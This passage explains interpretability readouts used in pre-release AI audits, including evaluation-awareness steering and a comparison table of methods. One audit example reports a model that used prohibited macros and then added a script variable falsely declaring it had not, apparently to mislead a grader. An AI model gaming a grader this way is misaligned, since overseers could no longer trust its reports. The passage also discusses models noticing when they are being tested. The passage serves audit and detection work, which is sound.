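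Readouts without labels can show where in the input a detection came from. Goldberg and colleagues tested which regions of one photograph contributed to the reading for "person". The usual method, which uses the general direction for the concept, highlighted jars and pans. They got a more accurate map by averaging the highest-scoring activations from that photograph and using the average as the target. On one image dataset and one text dataset, maps made this way agreed with human markings at least as well as the usual maps did, for all nine mapping techniques they tried. Such a map can show that a detector responded to the right region, but not which property of the region mattered.

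### Readouts in pre-release audits

Anthropic used several of these methods together before releasing models in 2026. In the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, researchers checked NLA explanations against training data and an attribution graph for the cases of unexpected languages and ignored tool results described earlier.

The auditors also steered the model by subtracting the direction for evaluation awareness, at increasing strengths, on nine evaluations of its alignment. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later ran an NLA on the transcripts and found almost no awareness in six of the evaluations, even without steering. On the other three, stronger subtraction reduced both the model's written remarks about being tested and the awareness that the NLA detected.

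The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's published assessment of the model, includes an NLA finding from a training transcript. The task prohibited macros (short commands that expand into longer code), but the model used one and added a variable to its script declaring that it hadn't. According to the NLA explanations, the model was thinking about a grader and meant the variable to mislead it. Anyone could see the false declaration by reading the script, but the motive came from the NLA explanations, and nobody has measured how often NLAs are wrong about motives.

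Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also compared NLA explanations with SAE latents. The latents generally supported the explanations, but the explanations were often more specific. For example, a latent for historical records could support the claim that a text is about Korean history without confirming which king the text mentions. Running NLAs on every token of a large training run takes too much compute, whereas running probes and SAEs might not. Anthropic's researchers plan to add NLA checks for unspoken evaluation awareness to future audits.

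### What each method needs and how it fails

| Method | What it needs | What it returns | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Examples with training labels for one concept | A score for that concept | It detects something that merely accompanies the concept, or its threshold stops working after a model update |
| Prompted probe | Training labels, a question, and another run of the model | A score for that concept | It costs more, and the model might recognise the question |
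| Single SAE latent | A trained SAE and a unit label | The strength of one named unit | The label is wrong, the latent misses many cases, or the concept has no latent |
| Probe on SAE latents | A trained SAE and training labels | A score that the user can trace to named units | It is often no more accurate than an ordinary probe and may generalise worse |
| Jacobian lens | The model's weights and a sample of ordinary prompts | A list of words the activation makes more likely | It misses concepts that take several tokens to write |
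| Activation oracle | A model trained to answer questions about activations, and a question | An answer in words | The question suggests the answer, or the oracle paraphrases nearby text |
| NLA | Two language models trained together on the target's activations | A description in words, with no question needed | Specific claims are often false, and the result depends on the layer |
| Attribution graph | A trained transcoder with labelled latents, and one prompt | A map of what contributed to one output | It leaves out how the model directed its attention, and it may not apply to other prompts |
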